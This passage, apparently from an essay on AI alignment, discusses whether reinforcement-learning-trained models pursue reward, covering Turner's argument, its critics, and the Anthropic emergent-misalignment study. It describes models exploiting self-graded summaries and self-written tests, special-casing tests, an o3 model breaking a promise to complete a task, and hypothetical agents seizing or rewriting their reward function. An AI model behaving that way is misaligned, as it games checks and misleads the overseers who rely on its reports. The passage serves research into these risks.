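Højmark and colleagues also cite a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, as evidence that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers don't intend can make it misbehave on prompts unlike those it was trained on. Telling the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable can partly prevent this. A diagram of the training task would not predict the misbehaviour on other prompts, because it shows only what earns reward in that task.

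### Do trained models pursue reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training doesn't usually produce agents that care about reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these need not involve any thought of reward. For example, if a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing and moving trash. The robot may later understand that it could press the button itself, but doing so would only train it to press buttons and wouldn't put any trash in the bin.

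One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing people who care mainly about it. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy don't show that real agents will care mainly about reward, because the proofs assume that the agent explores every option, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

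Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning over a model of the world. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the essayist Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Everitt and Hutter's agents fall outside Turner's argument in any case, because they choose plans by calculating expected reward. Turner grants that such an agent would seize control of its reward but doubts that real training produces one.

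The experiments with self-graded summaries and self-written tests used the kind of methods Turner has in mind, and the models still learned to exploit the path to reward. But this doesn't show that they wanted reward. A model that happens to give itself a high grade gets more reward, so training makes high grades more likely, whether or not the model has any notion of reward. The diagram correctly showed which behavior training would reinforce if the model came across it, but not what the model was pursuing.

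Turner's later essay centers on this distinction and defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Special-casing a test doesn't meet this definition. Language models rarely rewrote their own reward function in the earlier experiment that gave them the chance, and Turner takes this as support for the original claim. But Turner now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than they seemed in 2022, partly because language models have already learned the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce thoughts about it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal that explains good performance without unnecessary reasoning, but that the same is true of several related goals.

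The o3 results count against a strong reading of Turner's view, because the model's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. But they don't meet Turner's definition. The model broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward, and it didn't interfere with the grader.

Some of Turner's readers proposed a middle position, in which a model is a "weak" reward optimizer. One defined this as doing whatever would make the *untampered* reward function return a higher value, which is close to Everitt and Hutter's agents that judge plans by their current reward function. Such a model has a strong reason to special-case its tests, but none to rewrite the function. Another reader pointed out that if models pursue the reward signal itself, it becomes much more important for designers to protect the program that computes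 it.
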